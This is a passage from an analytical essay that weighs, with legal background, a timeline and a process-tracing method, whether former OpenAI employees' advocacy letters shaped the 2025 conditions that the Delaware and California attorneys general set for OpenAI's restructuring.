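# Did former employees shape the attorneys general's 2025 conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization?

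## OpenAI's restructuring and what counts as influence over it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in December 2015. They set it up as a charitable Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised version in October 2025, after accepting conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Several of those conditions concern the safety of OpenAI's models.

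Former OpenAI employees had urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge, as had charities, labor leaders and law professors. Musk was also suing OpenAI. Whether the former employees made a difference depends partly on charity and corporate law, which determine who could have stopped the deal, and partly on what counts as making a difference.

### A charity that ran a company

At first, donations funded the nonprofit. Musk pledged $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Counterclaims* (2025) in his lawsuit. Donors gave $137 million in cash in total, less than a third of it from Musk, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019, OpenAI's leaders thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

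They could not raise that through donations, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that investors could buy into. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed ceiling, which for first-round investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit controlled this company more directly than a majority shareholder would have. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a small management entity with the power to run the for-profit, so the nonprofit's directors governed the business themselves instead of electing other people to do it. The company's operating agreement, the contract that binds the owners of a limited liability company, put the duty to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter before "any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter is a 2018 statement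 of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with warnings about these priorities in a large purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

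In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", which the former employees' campaign later quoted against him. Six months after his testimony, the board removed him as chief executive. He returned after nearly all of OpenAI's staff took his side. The board's legal control was real, but the directors had found it very hard to use against management.

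The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' returns. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors at the scale it needed wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

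On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control. This was a partial reversal, because the plan still included the conversion to a PBC and removed the profit caps. Altman did not present it as a defeat, and told reporters that the new arrangement was "well over the bar" for raising money (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

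The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025), the board chair, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* and said that OpenAI had made "several changes" as a result of its talks with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. At closing, the two boards had nearly the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Kolter chairs the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews model safety and can require OpenAI to halt a release.

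### Why two state attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for misconduct, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too vaguely defined to sue for themselves, so American states give that job to a public official. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, identified the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

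California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI, though incorporated elsewhere, has its headquarters and holds charitable assets in the state. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI notes that this supervision extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Under section 12591, the attorney general may go to court to enforce the law, and no court may modify or terminate a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case.

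Neither official formally approved the deal. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta agreed in the memorandum that he "shall not object". Their leverage over OpenAI was the prospect of a lawsuit, which could do damage even if it failed. OpenAI had promised investors that it would convert within two years or return their money, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). A long court fight could have used up much of that time.

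It is unclear how such a fight would have ended. Axios noted that Delaware has a reputation for regulating nonprofits lightly. California's authority was also open to dispute, since a Delaware corporation can argue that Delaware law governs its internal affairs. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had raised that issue in a petition to Bonta in April 2025. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejected the coalition's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. But the company did not contest the scope of Bonta's authority, citing "the current posture of productive cooperation" with both offices. So nobody tested these powers, and OpenAI negotiated as though they were strong enough to worry about.

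### What a director owes, and to whom

Much of the argument in 2025 was about a technical question, namely what the people on each board must legally care about.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A charity's directors may consider investors' interests only where doing so helps its mission, and the attorney general can sue them if they breach their duty.

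A PBC's directors have more discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't rank these interests, and directors owe no duty to the public benefit's intended beneficiaries. A director's decision meets the legal standard if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very easy test to meet. Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests, though in a listed company $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less.

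This is why keeping the nonprofit in control did not satisfy the critics. In April, Not For Private Gain, a campaign co-led by the former employee Page Hedley, had written to the attorneys general that the December plan would remove any duty to the public that elected officials could enforce (Not For Private Gain, 2025). After the May decision, the campaign wrote again to say that the problem remained by default (Not For Private Gain, 2025). If a PBC director elected by the nonprofit favored profit over the mission, the nonprofit could fire that director, but the replacement would have the same duty to balance the two, would face the same facts, and might feel bound to decide the same way. The attorneys general would be a further step removed, because their authority extends only to the charity's board.

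The argument seems right to me about the statutory default, but it understates what a controlling shareholder can do in practice. Directors tend to listen to a shareholder who can dismiss them at will. The Foundation's 26 percent stake also exceeds the 2 percent threshold, so it could bring a suit itself. Companies can also adopt rules that override the default. Under the mission-only rule OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. The ordinary balancing duty still applies to all other decisions.

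### Three meanings of influence

"The former employees shaped the outcome" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most ambitious version, the reversal claim, is that OpenAI would not have reversed its December 2024 plan without the former employees. Supporting it requires evidence that the plan would have survived Musk's lawsuit, the coalitions' petitions and the attorneys general's review if the former employees had stayed quiet. It would be enough to have a record of either attorney general preparing to allow the plan, then changing course on reading the former employees' letter. Minutes showing that OpenAI's directors considered the other pressures manageable, but not the pressure from the former employees, would also be enough.

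A more modest version, the pressure claim, is that the former employees added to pressure that others were also applying. This can be true even if the reversal would have happened anyway, just as ten people can all push a car that eight could have moved. It requires evidence that the former employees' arguments reached the people deciding and carried some weight with them. The first part is easier to show. OpenAI's May 2025 letter to Bonta quoted a court brief by former employees, so its lawyers had certainly read it. But they wrote the letter ten days after the decision, and they quoted the brief because its praise for the 2019 structure suited OpenAI's own case. The pressure claim is also nearly impossible to disprove, since almost anyone who wrote to Bonta can make it, so the more useful question is how much the former employees added.

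The drafting claim is that the former employees supplied the content of particular terms. It can be true even if the reversal claim is false, because an attorney general already determined to extract concessions might still borrow their ideas about what to ask for. A term supports the drafting claim if it resembles an earlier request by the former employees and has no obvious source elsewhere. Other sources are hard to rule out here because the former employees were mostly asking OpenAI to keep promises it had already made. If a condition of October 2025 resembles both their letter and the 2019 operating agreement, the drafters may have taken it from the agreement.

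The former employees rarely acted alone, which complicates all three claims. Law professors, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups signed the April letter with them, so any influence the letter had cannot automatically be attributed to the former employees.

### Evidence that can sink a claim and evidence that can settle one

Political scientists who study single events use a method called process tracing for this sort of problem. The researcher works through the sequence of one case, rather than comparing many, and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true and how likely if it were false. Stephen Van Evera's 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* names the kinds of test that result, two of which matter most here.

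A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. If the April letter helped to cause the May decision, the letter must have come first. This explanation passes, because the campaign dates the letter to 17 April 2025, eighteen days before the announcement. Passing is only weak evidence that the letter had an effect, since plenty of other things also happened before 5 May. Failing the test, however, rules an explanation out. For example, the April letter cannot have prompted Delaware's review, because Jennings opened that review on 9 October 2024.

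A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly settle the matter if found, such as a credible, specific statement from an official that the letter was the reason for her position. The absence of such a statement proves little, because officials have few reasons to say whose letter persuaded them.

Bayes' rule shows why the two behave so differently. The odds on an explanation after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

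P(evidence if the explanation is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

The probabilities here are invented for illustration. If the letter mattered, the chance that it came before the decision is 1. If it did not matter, the chance is still perhaps 0.9, since the campaign was racing to write before OpenAI acted. The ratio is about 1.1, so the timing barely changes the odds that the letter mattered. An official's statement naming the letter would be stronger evidence if the chance of one were 0.2 had the letter been decisive and 0.01 had it not. Finding such a statement would multiply the odds that the letter was decisive by 20. Not finding one would multiply them by 0.8 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, which is a small reduction.

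If an official called the letter *a* reason, that would nearly settle the pressure claim but leave the reversal claim open. Such statements are also weaker evidence because they may only be polite. Altman wrote that the board decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the two attorneys general, but he named none of the leaders, and companies say such things whether or not those leaders changed anything.

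His mention of the attorneys general is stronger evidence because the Delaware Department of Justice also credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to like that account, since it made OpenAI look cooperative and the officials look effective. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI. Showing that the former employees influenced the attorneys general requires separate evidence.

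## What former employees did and asked for

The public record of the former employees' campaign consists mostly of three letters. Two went to Bonta and Jennings, in April and May 2025, and the third went to OpenAI in August. People who had never worked at the company helped write all three.

### Who sent the April letter

Not For Private Gain sent its first letter to the attorneys general on 17 April. The group delivered a copy to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April, according to the Texas television station NBC DFW, and published the letter the next day.

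The letter had three main authors, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Page Hedley is a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. Sunny Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, had founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology.

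News reports differed on how many former employees signed. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists nine, while the Associated Press reported Hedley and nine others. The signature page shows ten. Goldman's list omits Hedley, who signed at the top with the organizers rather than further down with the other former staff. Those nine are Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Earlier that month, five of them had also joined a court brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit.

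Ten of the 35 individuals who signed were former employees. The rest included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, law professors from Harvard, Columbia and UCLA, and staff of several advocacy groups. Two organizations also signed.

### The case against selling control at any price

The authors' legal argument began with the charity's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That is not the same as building AGI, which OpenAI chose as one way of serving that purpose. Under its Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve the same outcome. The authors quoted Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling an interviewer in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

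The distinction mattered because OpenAI defended the December 2024 plan largely on competitive grounds, saying that rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares and it could not. If OpenAI's mission were to build AGI, almost anything that helped it win the race would serve the mission. On the authors' reading, winning helps only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do. They doubted that it would be, and cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and had never given a safety team the 20 percent of its computing power that it had promised. They thought that the best reason to prefer OpenAI was that a charity with a duty to the public controlled it, and that the plan would remove that reason.

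Every failing the authors listed happened while the nonprofit was in control, which is awkward for their argument because it suggests that this control was not worth much. They replied in a footnote that the existing structure at least contained an enforceable commitment, and that the right response to violations was to enforce it. That seems legally correct, but it left them defending a board that, by their own account, had not restrained the company very well.

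They also argued that no sale price could make up for lost control, because a charity has to use its assets for its own purpose and no amount of money would buy the nonprofit a comparable say over AGI elsewhere. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Their legal precedent was a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. In their summary, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. They cited the ruling, which did not bind courts in Delaware or California, only as instructive.

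The former employees also had a narrower complaint about price. OpenAI had said the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. They argued that the nonprofit's new shares would replace an economic interest it already owned, so OpenAI had not put a price on the control the nonprofit was giving up.

Obsolete's reporter, who was sympathetic to the letter, raised a possible exception to the no-price rule. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, other companies could overtake it, so a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mandate to lobby for binding safeguards might do more for the mission than one that controlled OpenAI. That is a serious objection to the rule, but it doesn't support the December plan, under which the nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science. The rule also set the letter apart from the petition that the coalition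 of California nonprofits had sent to Bonta eight days earlier, which, as Goldman described it, focused on getting the charity fair market value. The April letter gave both officials a reason to object even if OpenAI offered a fair price.

### Six safeguards and a list of requests

The authors identified six safeguards in the existing structure, most of them drawn from Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, and assessed how the December plan would affect each. In May they revised the list to reflect OpenAI's partial reversal.

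| Safeguard in the existing structure | Under the December 2024 plan | After the May 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit owns the excess | Rumored no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
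| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

The campaign made two requests of the attorneys general. One was to investigate, and it supplied thirteen questions for them to ask. Unlike the campaign, the attorneys general could compel answers. The questions included what alternatives the board had considered, whether it had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and whether any director would receive equity in the new company.

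The other request was to stop the plan and preserve the safeguards. The authors wanted the duty to the mission to be enforceable by directors and by parties with a special interest in the matter, as well as by the attorneys general. They added that blocking the deal would not be enough, because the safeguards had not prevented management from trying to remove them. So they also asked for changes to the nonprofit's board:

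- Any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring should go.
- A majority of directors should have no direct or indirect personal interest in the for-profit.
- The board should have the expertise, staff, budget and information to oversee a company that investors valued at $300 billion.
- The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, should supervise these changes.

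The authors asked what safeguards would ensure that the systems OpenAI released were safe. That was the closest they came to asking for a safety committee that could halt the release of a model.

### The May letter

On 5 May OpenAI met the campaign's main demand by announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. The campaign wrote to both attorneys general again in a letter dated 12 May, according to Tong, in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*. Only five people signed this time: Hedley, Whitmer and his LASST colleague Vivian Dong, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had written a book on public benefit corporations. Hedley was the only former employee.

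They called the new plan a possible step in the right direction, but objected that OpenAI had promised "control" without explaining what the nonprofit would be able to do. OpenAI had said the nonprofit would be a large shareholder, but not that it would hold a majority of the votes. So they worked out what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI promised nothing further, and found it weaker than the existing arrangement in three ways.

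The operating agreement required that the mission come first, but the PBC's directors would no longer have to put it first. The nonprofit would also have less control. As a shareholder, it could elect directors and vote on fundamental transactions such as mergers, but it could not run the company from day to day. The authors quoted the Delaware Supreme Court, which said that a majority of votes does not by itself put a shareholder "in a position of active control". They also cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not yet settled whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors.

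As a result, the attorneys general would lose some of their oversight power, since they supervise only the nonprofit. Large shareholders could still sue to make the PBC pursue its public benefit, but the authors knew of no reported case of one doing so since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025). This didn't really answer the letter, whose objection was that voting control alone would not be enough, even if the nonprofit had it.

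The May letter was also much more specific than the April one about what the officials should require. It asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets a company's basic rules, to state that the company's directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests come second. It asked for wording at least as strong as the operating agreement's.

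They offered the attorneys general two ways to enforce this duty. OpenAI could sign a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it already had under the operating agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors. The contract would also protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. Or OpenAI could write another enforcement system into the certificate, as long as the oversight was at least as independent and robust as what the attorneys general already provided.

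It was unclear whether Delaware law would allow the first part of this request. The letter relied on a provision that lets a certificate of incorporation define and limit directors' powers in any way "not contrary to the laws of this State". But the state's public benefit corporation statute requires directors to balance several interests, and a certificate that always ranked one of them first might conflict with it. The letter did not address this possible conflict.

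The authors also narrowed their demands. They left aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI to stress the "singular importance" of an enforceable duty to the mission, though they warned that giving up the caps and ownership could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. An official who read both letters would have known that the campaign cared most about the enforceable duty.

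The May letter is the more natural place to look for language that an official might have borrowed, but only one former employee signed it. That is a problem for the claim that former employees supplied the content of particular terms.

### From May to October

Hedley kept making the case in public. On 22 May he discussed the revised plan with Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, in a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025).

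On 4 August the campaign's lead authors published an open letter to OpenAI with The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labor and nonprofit organizations in California. More than 100 people and groups signed, including nine former members of OpenAI's team, according to Encode AI (2025). Helen Toner, who was on the board that removed Altman in 2023, also signed.

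The August letter contained seven questions for OpenAI. Most covered concerns from the spring, such as the legal duty to the mission, directors' financial conflicts, the profit caps and the Charter. Another was about the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the for-profit. In May the campaign had proposed using the powers in that agreement as the baseline for judging any new form of control, but OpenAI had never published the full text. The letter was an attempt to embarrass OpenAI into disclosure and contained no request to the attorneys general. The campaign continued after the recapitalization, and Not For Private Gain was still publishing updates on the conditions in September 2026.

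### No recorded meetings with either office

The two letters are the only known contact between former employees and either attorney general's office. There is no public record of a meeting or call.

Whitmer came closest to describing a working relationship with the two offices, in 80,000 Hours' November 2025 interview *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. The interviewer said LASST had been making submissions to both offices for about a year. Whitmer said the coalition had tried to act as "adjunct helpers" to the officials' staff by giving them information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves. He did not claim to know how they had used it. As a possible sign that they had paid attention, he mentioned that one of the October documents contains the word "primacy", a term he considered nonstandard and the campaign had used in its advocacy.

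That is weak evidence, because OpenAI had used the word first. Its website had described the "primacy of the mission above all", and Not For Private Gain quoted that passage in the May letter. It also seems unlikely that someone who regularly talked with the officials would need to rely on a single word to tell whether they had been listening.

Meetings could still have taken place without a public record. In April, Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, and a call between a campaigner and a staff lawyer would not normally become public. The campaign sent Bonta's copy of the April letter to his department's Public Inquiry Unit, but OpenAI addressed its own letter of 15 May to the same unit, so the address is weak evidence that the campaign lacked a more direct contact.

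OpenAI's access to the officials is much better documented. Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI's legal team attended a meeting in Wilmington, Delaware, in early September 2025, and that both attorneys general then wrote to the company about risks to children and teenagers. Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month. Bonta said afterwards that he found Altman "authentically committed" to addressing the problems he had raised, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). People know about that meeting because Bonta chose to talk about it and OpenAI confirmed it. He may have had less reason to mention talks with OpenAI's critics while he was still negotiating with the company.

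### Why officials might have listened to them

The former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff. Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, said that leaders repeatedly called the duty to humanity a legally binding promise, according to NBC DFW. The former employees who filed the court brief said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people worried about safety, The Decoder reported. Such accounts could have mattered in a lawsuit. According to the April letter, California courts will consider outside evidence that supports a reasonable reading of a charity's articles, while Delaware courts will consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous.

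But the officials hardly needed former employees to tell them this, because Altman had said much the same to Congress. The April letter's 91 footnotes cite court filings, OpenAI's web pages, recorded interviews, news reports and legal authorities, all of which an outsider could have found. The signatories also had little inside knowledge of the plan. None of them was still at OpenAI in 2025, and Hedley had left before the capped-profit company existed. They marked two safeguards "unknown" in April, and both were still "unknown" in May.

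The attorneys general could demand documents from OpenAI, so they were better able than outside advocates to learn why the board wanted to restructure, as Whitmer acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. He thought outside advocates had been most useful in explaining how ordinary questions of corporate governance change when a company expects to build a technology that transforms society. Former employees could speak to that with some authority, but so could Hinton or Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who also signed the April letter.

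People also tend to believe witnesses who speak against their own interests. OpenAI paid many of its staff partly in equity, and anyone who still held some might have gained from a plan that removed the profit caps. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes on his blog, reported in 2024 that departing employees who criticized OpenAI could lose all the equity they had earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI gave up those terms soon after her report, so the signatories were probably not risking their shares by signing in 2025. The April letter does not identify which of them still owned any. Hedley may never have had any, since he left before OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary.

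OpenAI's spokesperson suggested that the signatories had a different interest, telling Goldman that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company. The campaign responded that none of the former employees who signed the letter worked there. It also kept some distance from Musk, who owns another competitor. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit while others were "understandably cynical" about it. That distance may have helped with Bonta, whose office had just refused to let Musk sue on California's behalf because of his personal and financial interests in OpenAI's assets.

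The former employees' clearest contribution was probably publicity. Goldman's headline attributed the letter to ex-employees, and Obsolete's listed "OpenAI alums" before the Nobel laureates. A letter from more than 30 professors and campaigners with no connection to the company would probably have received less coverage.

The former employees' share of the content is much harder to establish. LASST says it helped organize the coalition and that its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off" the original plan. It had also helped Encode AI write its own court brief in Musk's case, and says the brief prompted public advocacy against the restructuring. Both organizations were therefore active in the dispute in their own right, and their lawyers could have made most of the April letter's arguments without help from former employees. One former employee, Hedley, was a main author of the letter,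 but no public document distinguishes his drafting from Whitmer's or Gandhi's.

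## Timing and participants' accounts of the May 2025 decision

Both attorneys general's offices had been questioning OpenAI for months when Not For Private Gain wrote to them in April, so the letter did not start the scrutiny that OpenAI later credited for its change of plan. It could still have affected what the officials asked for or how hard they pressed. The dates resolve some of this, but the rest depends on the accounts of participants, nearly all of whom had a reason to prefer their own version.

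### The state reviews before April 2025

In October 2024, after press reports that OpenAI might become a for-profit, Jennings asked the company's lawyers to let her office review any such deal before it closed, Axios reported. Taylor replied in a statement that a restructuring would keep the nonprofit in existence and give it "full value for its current stake" in the business, but he did not say that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office later hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, which does not say when. With its own lawyers and bankers, the office would have depended less on outsiders for analysis.

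California's review is harder to date. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), published on 28 October, Bonta said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half". That would put the start around April 2024, five months before Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move its core business out of the nonprofit's control. He may have been rounding up, or he may have been counting an earlier inquiry, since the consumer group Public Citizen wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general about OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023.

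According to CalMatters (2025), Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was in talks with Bonta's office, and on 6 December Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin sent the company written questions. He asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth, and requested a reply by 8 January. Bonta's office would not tell CalMatters whether OpenAI had replied, saying it could not comment on "an ongoing investigation".

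Delaware disclosed its own investigation around the new year, in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reported that Musk's side welcomed the investigation but said it had come too late to protect him. When his lawyers asked the court in November 2024 to block the restructuring, they argued that OpenAI "may never obtain" the approvals it needed from the two attorneys general, according to a later court filing by OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had therefore known since late 2024 that the states might withhold approval.

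The campaign wrote near the end of this sequence.

| Date | Event | Days before the 5 May announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware opens its review | 208 |
| 6 December 2024 | California sends OpenAI written questions | 150 |
| 9 April 2025 | A coalition of California nonprofits petitions Bonta | 26 |
| 14 April 2025 | Bonta's office refuses to let Musk sue on the state's behalf | 21 |
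| 17 April 2025 | Not For Private Gain writes to both attorneys general | 18 |
| 23 April 2025 | Not For Private Gain publishes its letter | 12 |
| 1 May 2025 | A judge dismisses some of Musk's claims and lets others proceed | 4 |

### What the intervals can show

Delaware's review had been under way for 190 days when the campaign sent its letter. California's had been under way for about a year by Bonta's count, but only 132 days if it began with Lamerdin's questions. The officials had the letter for at most 18 days before OpenAI's announcement, which came 208 days after Delaware opened its review. OpenAI's board had the letter for 13 days before the announcement.

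No participant has said publicly when the board and the two offices began to discuss leaving the nonprofit in charge. The general idea existed by February 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta on 15 May that the board had made the formal decision "this month", which places it between 1 and 5 May. In the week the campaign published its letter, OpenAI was still defending the December plan. It told the Associated Press, in a story carried by MarketBeat, that it would keep a nonprofit arm alongside the public benefit corporation.

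This weakens the reversal claim but does not refute it. If OpenAI was looking at ways to preserve the nonprofit's power two months before the campaign sent its letter, the letter did not give the board the idea, though it might still have helped the directors decide.

Eighteen days was long enough for state lawyers to read the letter, adopt its argument and put it to OpenAI, and for the board to give way, though that is quick for a public office. The board did not have to settle much by 5 May beyond agreeing in principle that the nonprofit would keep control, which directors can do at a single meeting. O'Brien and Beaty reported that Taylor would not say that day how large a stake the nonprofit would hold, and ten days later OpenAI's lawyers were still writing that "details remain to be determined".

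The short gap is still poor evidence that the letter worked. Judged by timing alone, the most likely cause would be the 1 May court ruling that sent part of Musk's case toward a trial.

Developments in Musk's lawsuit could also have strengthened the attorneys general without any help from the campaign. On 14 April, Bonta's office served Musk with its refusal to join the suit, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office told him he had not shown that the state's joining would benefit the public, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Then the judge ruled on 1 May that Musk had no standing to pursue claims on the nonprofit's behalf, which left that job more clearly to Bonta and Jennings. These events could explain a decision in early May about as well as the letter does.

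The chronology does allow one good argument that the letter influenced what the officials asked for. In the lines Axios quoted, Jennings worried about "charitable assets" passing to private interests "without due consideration". Lamerdin's questions were also about assets and their value. OpenAI might have satisfied both by paying a fair price. The campaign argued in April that no price would be enough, and within three weeks OpenAI had stopped trying to buy out the nonprofit's control. If the two offices shifted their focus from price to control that spring, the letter is one possible source of the reasoning.

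The Delaware Department of Justice gave a different account in its October 2025 release, saying that Jennings had three aims from the start of her review, including "maintaining the NFP's control over the PBC" (NFP means the nonprofit). On that account, she wanted this outcome six months before the campaign asked for it. Her office wrote the list a year later, when it knew the final terms, and the aims match those terms suspiciously well. But Axios quoted only a few sentences of her letter, and control of a company is itself an asset, so her concern for "charitable assets" may have included control all along. The offices' correspondence with OpenAI from that winter would probably show which account is right, but little of it is public.

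### OpenAI's explanation

In OpenAI's 5 May announcement, Taylor gave the same explanation as Altman in nearly the same words, citing civic leaders and a "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. The two statements are therefore best treated as one account, which the company worded carefully. It gives the order of events without stating what caused the decision.

The account suited OpenAI, which still needed both attorneys general not to object and lost nothing by thanking them publicly. Naming Musk would have given him something to quote in court, and naming the former employees would have conceded that they were at least partly right to accuse the company of abandoning its mission. Taylor and Altman's failure to mention Musk or the former employees is therefore weak evidence that neither had any effect. The reference to the attorneys general deserves more weight than the reference to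 civic leaders, because companies don't usually like to suggest that regulators changed their directors' minds.

People also disagreed about how much OpenAI had reversed. Taylor described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The finance chief of SoftBank, a large Japanese investor in OpenAI, compared it with the December plan and said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Taylor was probably talking about who controlled the company and SoftBank about what it would own. If both were literally right, the December plan would have been almost the same as the existing structure, which nobody in the dispute believed.

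Musk's lawyers, who wanted to continue the suit, called the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. OpenAI's description also changed with its needs. In April 2026, when it was trying to persuade the court not to unwind the recapitalization, its lawyers called the final deal "substantially different" from the original.

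Altman said that OpenAI's investors could accept the reversal. If so, moderate pressure might have been enough to bring it about, which makes it harder to argue that any one group's contribution was necessary.

### The attorneys general's accounts

On the day of the announcement, Bonta's office told O'Brien and Beaty that it was reviewing the new plan and said, "we are in continued conversations with Open AI." Jennings's office did not reply in time for their article.

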